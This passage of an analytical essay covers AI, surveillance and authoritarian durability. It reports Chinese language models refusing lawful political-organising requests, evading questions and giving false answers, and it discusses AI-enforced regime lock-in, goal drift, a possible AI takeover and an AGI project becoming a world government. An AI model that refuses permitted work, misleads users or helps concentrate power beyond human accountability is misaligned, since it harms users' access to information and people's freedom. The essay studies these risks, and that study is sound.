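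Repression also helped the AI firms. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half the extra products were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring in money and give firms access to huge amounts of data they can use to develop other products. Firms without contracts did not seem to be harmed. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, contrary to the common view that autocracies are bad at inventing things.

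*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a working paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition from China, particularly when they faced unrest. Neither study covers language models, which became widely available only after the protest data ended in 2020.

### Censorship inside language models

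A chatbot can leave out information without the user ever learning that it exists, whereas people can usually tell when a censor has deleted their post. China's 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 standard directs developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

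Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

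The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. Chinese training data might explain part of the gap, since censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet. But a model's country of origin made more difference than the language of the question. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, though one model is not enough to prove it. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish cause.

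Censorship extends to images too. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a Global Issues interview, gives the example of an Alibaba model that responded to a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang by describing people "holding signs with incorrect statements".

Refusal rates don't show what the censorship is meant to prevent. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese and four American models in English with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Versions of the same request differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The study also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or just express an opinion.

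| Type of request | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but not with the same petition in China. Chinese models also refused 54% of requests for help organising in support of the government, but only 24% of requests to express support. People who learn to organise for the government could later organise against it. The refusals match earlier research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese social media censors often tolerated harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together, even in support of the state.

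The American models showed a weaker version of both patterns, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause. The contrast between China and other places was also much smaller when Liu and colleagues questioned the Chinese models in Chinese. In Chinese, the models evaded the question in 23% of their political answers, often by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore underestimate the censorship.

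State propaganda can influence even American AI models through their training data, without any government giving orders to an AI company. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.64% of the documents in a large public collection of Chinese training text contained passages closely matching state-scripted or state-curated news. That was about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers gave an open-weight American model extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to give more favourable answers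 about governments that controlled the press more tightly.

### The dictator's information problem

The more power a dictator has to punish disloyalty, the more reason everyone has to fake loyalty, so a powerful dictator cannot tell who really supports him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described this problem in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The economist Timur Kuran calls such faking "preference falsification", which means publicly expressing views one doesn't privately hold.

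Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In a simplified version of his model, ten people each decide whether to protest based on how many others have joined. One will protest alone, two need two others, and the rest need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The protest stops at one person. But if one of the people who needed two others becomes slightly angrier and now needs only one, she joins. That makes two protesters, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have joined. A secret police force that knew everyone disliked the government could still fail to predict this, because it would also have to know how brave each person was.

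AI might let rulers find out what people think in private. The political scientist Xu Xu argued in 2021 that digital surveillance lets dictators identify their real opponents, so they can arrest those people and spend less on keeping everyone else happy. He found that in Chinese counties that adopted new surveillance systems, security spending and arrests of activists rose while the provision of public goods fell. These findings support the fear that rulers will look after people less once they can control them more cheaply.

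Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued the opposite in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, saying that AI could trap autocrats in "spirals of delusion". A system trained on censored posts, what frightened citizens say and officials' exaggerated accounts of their successes will reproduce those distortions. A ruler may trust the results more than he would trust an adviser, because they seem objective, and act on them in ways that distort the next round of data. Democracies have flawed data too, but elections and a free press sometimes expose the mistakes.

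The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of information. Police can check whether a camera has identified the right man by stopping him and looking at his papers, but nobody can easily check a model's estimate of how many people secretly want the government to fall. AI is therefore likely to be more useful to an autocrat for finding particular opponents than for judging whether a policy is working. Private messages may be more honest than public ones, but only until people realise the police are reading them.

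Censorship by AI could make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues note that rulers have reason to tolerate some criticism because it reveals corruption and failing policies. Yet the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Three of the four could reliably tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests, so confusion does not explain their refusals. Developers may be overcautious because they risk punishment for allowing too much criticism but not for allowing too little.

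Bureaucratic rivalries add to the difficulty. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) say that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out. They describe AI as a way to work around this fragmentation rather than fix it, and warn that it may create new weaknesses. A better view of local agencies would help the leadership only if those agencies entered honest data.

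### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Elected governments can buy the same technology, and in 2026 the United States had a public fight over the terms. In July 2025 Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass spying on Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

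Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

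Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts reached different results. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful in August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It found that the department had "ample support" for seeing its continued use of Claude as a security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

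The department's argument is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and few people would want arms manufacturers to decide which lawful orders an army may carry out. A commander also needs to know that a system will work in an emergency.

The weakness of this argument is that "lawful" may permit a great deal. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, for example. People used to have some privacy even where the law did not protect it, because nobody had time to go through such records for the whole population. AI removes that practical limit, and legislators may take years to replace it with a legal one. Until they do, a supplier's terms could be one of the few remaining limits, though a weak one, because the government can buy from another supplier.

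Ryan and colleagues argue that the harm AI does in democracies, such as racial profiling and wrongful debt collection, usually comes from neglect, whereas in China the state intends it. This difference matters, but surveillance systems outlast the governments that buy them, so a later leader with worse intentions could use the systems already in place.

### Why better policing is not total control

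Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that police with more facial recognition prevented some unrest, but that much still occurred. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Language models may have made the police more effective since then, but nobody has yet published a comparable measurement of this effect.

The studies of chatbots measure what a model refuses or distorts, but not what its users end up believing. Testing that would take experiments on persuasion. This matters because totalitarian governments want to change what people think, and someone who gets an evasive answer from a chatbot may conclude only that the subject is forbidden.

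In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid controls, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police trace people afterwards through their phones. The government abandoned most of the controls within weeks, so the protesters may have got much of what they wanted, though some went to jail.

Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh used an agency to monitor phone and internet traffic, and cut off the internet during the student protests of 2024. The government still fell that August, when the army told Hasina that its soldiers would not enforce her curfew and she fled the country. Surveillance could help her government identify its opponents, but the government still needed soldiers to act against them.

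## Whether a tyranny supported by AI could last forever

Hasina fell because her soldiers would not act for her, but tyrannies also end in other ways. A banned book in Orwell's *1984* lists four: outsiders conquer the ruling group, the masses revolt against its inefficiency, a discontented middle group becomes strong enough to replace it, or the rulers lose the will to govern. The list omits the leader's death. Economic failure should also be listed separately, because it can turn officials as well as crowds against a government.

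Recent tyrannies have fallen or weakened in six different ways. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945, twelve years after Hitler took power. Junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974, and crowds drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979. Mao's death in 1976 let Deng Xiaoping dismantle much of his system. The Asian financial crisis brought down Suharto's government in Indonesia in 1998. In the Soviet Union, few officials were still willing to fight for communism by 1991.

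Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. These regimes spent a total of 4,587 years in power, so at most about 6% of them ended in a typical year. A regime here means the group that supplies the leaders, and it can outlast any one of them, as Egypt's did when Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same group, replaced the assassinated President Sadat in 1981. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as the Shah's did in Iran. On these figures, an autocracy had a less than 3% chance of becoming a democracy in a given year.

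Most of the danger to dictators comes from people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth.

### Weak successors and free neighbours

Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived, but the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), concludes that they could have lasted much longer. Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while their policies were starving millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

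Caplan therefore sees succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let people criticise Stalin, which demoralised the party faithful. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse under Gorbachev by considering only hard-liners for leader in 1985.

New leaders lost faith largely because they could see freer countries doing better. Senior officials knew this best because they were the most likely to travel. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. Caplan's worst case is a world with no free countries left for comparison, because one totalitarian government rules everyone or a few divide the world among them.

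Caplan may underrate the economy's role. Gorbachev's colleagues chose him partly because Soviet growth had stalled, so economic weakness helped end the system by changing what its leaders believed. North Korea is evidence against the other half of the theory. One family has ruled it as a closed country since 1948, and it is far poorer than South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make removing the family extremely dangerous.

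Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents stay free to decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most about a 20% chance of forming, because 25% of 20% is 5%.

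Caplan calls his estimate a considered guess, and it covers only totalitarian rule over the whole world. He thought merely authoritarian governments were more durable, since many of them keep people prosperous enough that seeing life abroad does little to weaken the government. AI plays little part in the estimate. Caplan doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its lead long enough to subdue the others. He also thought better surveillance would add little, because the real threat to a totalitarian regime is the secret sceptic inside the party. He worried that brain scans might find such people, but a regime that replaced party officials with AI wouldn't need to look for them.

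### Keeping a dead ruler's goals in force

The most detailed case that AI could make a regime permanent is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It assumes artificial general intelligence that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it does not assume superintelligence. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such systems and let it defend itself, it could spend millions of years, and perhaps trillions, pursuing almost any goals its founders chose. They do not predict that anyone will do this, and they point out that the same methods could protect democracy or basic rights.

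The institution would first have to preserve a record of what its founder wanted. Written texts do this badly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of a new technology. A ruler could instead leave behind an AI system that had spent years learning his views, or possibly a working digital copy of his brain. Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and, where they differ, using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in many different places.

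An AI system's goals could also drift, because it has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest taking an unaltered copy out of storage for every important decision, briefing it and asking for its judgement. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Because a briefing can be slanted, several copies would receive the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Trusted copies would also test the working systems in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could keep it from them, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology.

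Finally, the institution would have to enforce its decisions. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme option, in which every person has a full-time AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, renting hardware that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, and a dominant institution could probably manage with much less surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

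MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Stalin is a poor example because every copy would presumably want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that copies of a human mind might fight one another, and expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control.

| Cause of collapse | What AI could change | What would have to be true |
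|---|---|---|
| Succession | A stored AI system applies the ruler's goals after his death | The system understood those goals correctly from the start |
| Split in the elite | AI systems with the same goals replace generals and officials | No faction can retrain the systems for itself |
| Revolt | AI police obey, and strikes do no damage | AI does all essential work, including its own maintenance |
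| Foreign defeat | Loyal AI forces outnumber any attacker's | No rival has comparable AI, or defence is much easier than attack |
| Economic failure | AI runs production and reports honestly on it | The ruler has not trained the AI to flatter him |
| Loss of belief | The regime stops relying on officials who might lose faith | The AI's goals do not drift as it learns |

Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Few dictators are totalitarian, so this doesn't refute Caplan, but it suggests that immortality alone would not stop most dictators from losing power.

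### How small the yearly risk would have to be

If a regime has the same chance of collapse, h, every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Time until it is as likely as not to have fallen | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11 years | 0.2% | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
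| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 99% | 90% |

To cut its yearly risk of collapse from 2% to 0.01%, a regime has to remove 99.5% of that risk. Suppose the six causes of collapse contribute equally to the 2%, and AI completely removes five of them. The sixth still leaves a yearly risk of 0.33%, which gives the regime only about a 4% chance of lasting a thousand years. To reach 0.01%, everything in the last column of the earlier table would have to be true, or very nearly. However, the causes overlap. A regime that permanently settled its succession, for example, would also prevent many of the quarrels that split elites.

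To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a tyranny would need a yearly risk of collapse of only about one in ten million. Natural disasters would be a small threat over shorter periods. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century that one will destroy humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, and AI systems with stored energy could survive an asteroid or eruption that blotted out the sun. Even a tyranny that ruled the Earth might not last forever, because it would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

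A regime's yearly risk of collapse could fall over time. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use each period of security to arrange a longer one. They might use ten fairly safe years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. A regime whose risk starts at 2% a year and halves every 20 years has about a 45% chance of never collapsing. It has about a one-in-three chance of falling in its first 20 years, so its opponents would have by far their best opportunity at the beginning, while it still needed some people and its AI was still unreliable.

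### What could still bring it down

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls the task facing such a regime "a tall order". The regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

Rulers who punish bad news are vulnerable to surprises. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A regime that banned new ideas to keep its AI stable would face fewer surprises but might handle them worse. Finnveden and colleagues see cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about whether a regime could suppress its opponents, because an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might disable a regime that ran everything through one system.

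Mistakes in the AI's goals are harder to guard against than damaged data. Voting among copies corrects errors that arise separately in each copy, but if the original system misunderstood what the ruler wanted, every backup would have the same error. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant regime could take its time over alignment, since it would need only human-level AI and would have no competitors to hurry it. They are still less sure of this step than of the others, and cannot rule out every source of drift. But a failure of this kind might lead to an AI takeover instead of freeing the people under the regime.

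If several people set up the regime, they would have to agree on what to make permanent. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors promised collective leadership, but within four months they had arrested one of their own, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that future rulers could agree on a compromise and build AI to stop anyone from breaking it. This might work once the AI was running, but until then each ruler would have a reason to cheat.

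A ruler might also change his mind. If an immortal dictator had even a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to give people their freedom, he would probably do so within a thousand years. The chance may be lower than that for a ruler who never has to listen to criticism. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that a sole ruler might be surrounded by yes-men, whereas several rulers with different views could challenge one another. MacAskill adds that future technology might let people make their own beliefs permanent.

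A dictator who wanted his rule to be permanent would therefore have to protect it from his own later doubts by giving the AI instructions that not even he could change, but then he would no longer really be in charge. Most people who seize power want to use it themselves, so many would probably keep the ability to change the instructions and accept the risk that someone else might steal or inherit that ability.

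Predictions that a regime will last forever have a poor record. Hitler's followers talked of a thousand-year Reich. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves, and twelve years later the Soviet Union was gone. People who think AI could make a tyranny permanent can fairly reply that those regimes depended on people, who age, quarrel and lose faith, but nobody has tested whether a regime that relied on AI instead would last. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named this as a weak point of his own case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

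Experience could not settle the matter quickly either. If AI-run regimes went a combined 1,000 years without a collapse, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk of collapse was below about 0.3%. Showing that it was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a collapse. Until then, the answer depends mostly on how far one trusts the theory. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI can lower the risk to 0.01% a year, and otherwise expects it to stay at 2%, should give such a regime, once established, about a 9% chance of lasting a thousand years.

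## World government and the routes by which AI could lead to it

A tyrannical world government would produce Caplan's worst case, a world with no free countries left for comparison. Nobody could flee it, and no foreign army could bring it down. Even so, many people who hated tyranny have wanted a world government, usually because they feared war more. Some researchers now think AI could lead to one even if nobody sets out to create it.

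### What counts as a world government

A world government is a single authority that can make laws for every state and enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) gives the legal scholar Richard Falk's list of minimum features: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party, disarmament of every state, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some central leadership. No such government exists. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, but it has no army of its own, and any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions.

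| Arrangement | What it does | What a state can do if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binds states to promises they have chosen to make | Refuse to sign, or withdraw, as North Korea did from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |
| Inspectorate | Checks whether states keep their promises and reports the results | Expel the inspectors and risk punishment by other states |
| Federation | Makes law on some matters and leaves the rest to its members | Obey on those matters, or try to secede |
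| Dominant state | Gets its way through force or money, without making law for others | Resist and take the consequences |
| World government | Makes and enforces law over every state | Obey or rebel |

A federation that included every state would be a world government with limited powers. A dominant state would become a world government in practice if it could give orders to all the others and none could resist. Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader and covers any single decision-making body at the top of the world order, good or bad. A democratic world federation would be a singleton, and so would an AI system that had taken over the world.

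A proposed AI inspectorate would not be a world government unless it could also force states to comply, though critics of AI regulation sometimes describe it as one.

### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant made the classic case against a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a league of free republics that would keep the peace among its members without ruling them. Two centuries later, the philosopher John Rawls reached much the same conclusion, expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

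Kant thought that reason pointed towards a world republic, but that states would never agree to one and would have to make do with a league. He also thought nobody had the right to force a state into a larger union, because its people already lived under laws of their own. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of his argument, stresses that for Kant a state's rights depend on those of the individuals who form it. An empire that annexed a country for the sake of world peace would therefore wrong its people as well as its government.

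Kant predicted that a world government would become despotic and then collapse into anarchy, which would at least end the despotism. Laws weakened with distance in his day because orders took months to arrive and distant officials could ignore them. A government that relied on AI to administer its laws could apply them everywhere at once, and might stay despotic without collapsing. Kant also expected differences of language and religion to keep nations from merging, but machine translation has already made language less of a barrier.

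### The bomb and the case for a world state

Thomas Hobbes, who thought people needed a powerful sovereign to protect them from one another, saw no need for a sovereign over the whole world. He wrote in 1651 that although states constantly threatened each other, they still protected their subjects' livelihoods. Nuclear weapons weakened this argument, because no government could protect its people from them. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons.

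The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further the same year. He wanted an international government to have the world's only atomic bombs, air force and battleships, so that nobody could resist it. If the Soviet Union would not join, he thought the West should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war. Russell had gone to prison in 1918 for his writing against the First World War, but fear of the bomb made him willing to risk another war.

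The American government also proposed international control, though only of atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could help make a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest of the industry. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

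The Baruch Plan would have set up something close to a world government for a single industry, atomic energy. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first, and it insisted on keeping its veto because it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it. The plan had stalled by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Anyone proposing an AI treaty with similar powers would have to settle the same two questions: who gives up an advantage first, and who controls the authority.

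### Wendt's inevitable world state

Some scholars think a world state will come whether or not anyone campaigns for it. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described him as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations.

Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Such a state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, rely on national armies and do without a single leader. He thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it extended to the whole planet.

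His argument begins with what he calls the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to acknowledge that they have rights, and will fight if others refuse. Rivalry between states produces increasingly destructive weapons, so states lose more by fighting. They therefore learn to accept one another's sovereignty, then to settle disputes peacefully, and then to defend one another against attack.

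Wendt doesn't think states can stop there. A state that keeps its sovereignty can still change its mind and attack, so everyone else's safety depends on its goodwill. Pettit objects to the kindly master for much the same reason. Wendt argues that only an authority that can enforce people's rights would make them secure, so small countries will keep pressing for one. As destructive weapons spread, great powers will find it harder to refuse.

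Wendt cites, as evidence of a long-term trend, an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But the trend has recently reversed. United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Wendt replies that people will only join a larger union once others have recognised them as separate. That may be true, but if both mergers and break-ups count as progress, the theory is very hard to refute.

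Shannon (2005) objected in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that very little apart from death is beyond human choice. Wendt relied on Daniel Deudney's work on destructive technology, but Deudney has concluded from it that states should bind one another through mutual restraints, with no ruler above them.

Wendt replies to Kant that a despotic world empire would not last, because the people it refused to treat as equals would keep rebelling and suppressing them would take a lot of resources. AI could greatly reduce the resources needed, so this reply is weaker now than it was in 2003. His other reply, that sovereign states already kill foreigners without having to answer to them, is still persuasive. He asks to whom the United States was accountable for the civilians it had killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

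### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Russell and Einstein were responding to a weapon that already existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if someone invented a worse one. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be uninvented. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

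Bostrom starts from the premise that some future technology may let one person or a small group devastate civilisation, which he defines as killing at least 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Building a nuclear bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But nobody knew that in advance, and he asks us to imagine that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. He considers it an open question whether a technology this dangerous and easy to use is possible, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

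Bostrom then argues that today's world could not cope with such a discovery. Even well-run states cannot prevent every murder, and no authority can make all states cooperate. If one person in a million would destroy a city despite certain punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%, because for many possible weapons the remaining people would still be more than enough. Secrecy would fail once other scientists made the same discovery, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass.

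Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require police who could stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and some form of global governance that could make every state cooperate. A country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Global governance would also have to restrain governments. If a new weapon let whoever struck first win safely, each government would be afraid to wait. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might have this effect.

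To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station". An officer there can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuses.

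Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. That is about $1.1 trillion, far less than Finnveden and colleagues' full-time AI watchers would have cost. The saving depends on the AI rarely passing recordings to human officers. If it passed on one minute per person per day, checking the recordings would take nearly 17 million officers working eight-hour days.

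Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He says his argument gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against are stronger. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress". He also discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that risk. In practice he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

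*Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson's response to an earlier version of Bostrom's argument, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Even if Bostrom is right about the danger, the people who ran the system would themselves be a small group able to devastate civilisation, and his argument does not require them to be accountable. He acknowledges that, for this danger, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency. Peter Thiel fears that arguments of this kind will lead to tyranny.

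### How an AI project could become a world government

A world government might also arise by accident. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence could turn into one. It is a short note that its author presents as work in progress.

By default, the project's governing board would decide what goals the AI should have. If alignment works, the board would control the AI and the later systems it helps build. A large enough intelligence explosion could then give the project an overwhelming lead. The project might automate nearly all the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could still choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

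Forethought admits that these examples are speculative. Whether anything like them happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. For now, the leading companies' small leads and their reliance on outside chipmakers make such an outcome less likely.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position, because its government has far more force and can take the company over. It would also be the least accountable. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. If it obeyed the company's formal rules, the chief executive might still outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the rules held, the world's government would answer mainly to the company's largest shareholders.

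A single state would be harder to stop. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply equipment for making chips, unless it shared its AI. The only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips is Dutch. If those threats failed, the state could defeat its rivals or leave them too weak to refuse its orders. An autocracy that won this way would answer to nobody, and a democracy would answer only to its own voters. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population. Britain's democracy did not make India free, because British voters could remove the governments that ruled India and almost all Indians could not.

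A coalition of democracies would be more accountable, because its other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. Forethought prefers this option if the first project is going to become a world government. But a coalition could also include every country needed to make advanced chips and would have fewer powerful rivals, so it would be harder for outsiders to resist.

States could instead agree to create a shared authority that included everyone. This might be less democratic than it sounds, because most of the world's people live in countries without free and fair elections. Unless those people could vote for their own representatives, governments they had not chosen would speak for them. Forethought also doubts that the United States would give up so much power, and thinks that pushing for a global democracy might lead the country to go ahead alone.

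Forethought also argues that the gain from including everyone is fairly small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters makes the number of people represented a hundred million times larger, while going from a few hundred million voters to eight billion makes it only ten or so times larger. This is a reasonable measure of the variety of opinions a government hears, but not of freedom. On Pettit's view, the billions of people outside the coalition would live under a master no matter how many voters the coalition had.

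Forethought bases another of its arguments on a survey of 24 countries. 64% of respondents approved of having their country run by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Those answers are worrying, but someone who likes the idea of a strong leader may still object to losing the vote.

### Votes, deadlines and promises

If a coalition governed the world, its voting rules would matter a great deal. With one vote per country, a nation of three million people would have over 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robot carers to raise huge numbers of children. Forethought therefore suggests giving each country a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by population, but concedes that fixed weights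 could become very unfair over time. The UN Security Council already has this problem, since Britain and France still hold the vetoes they received in 1945 and India has none.

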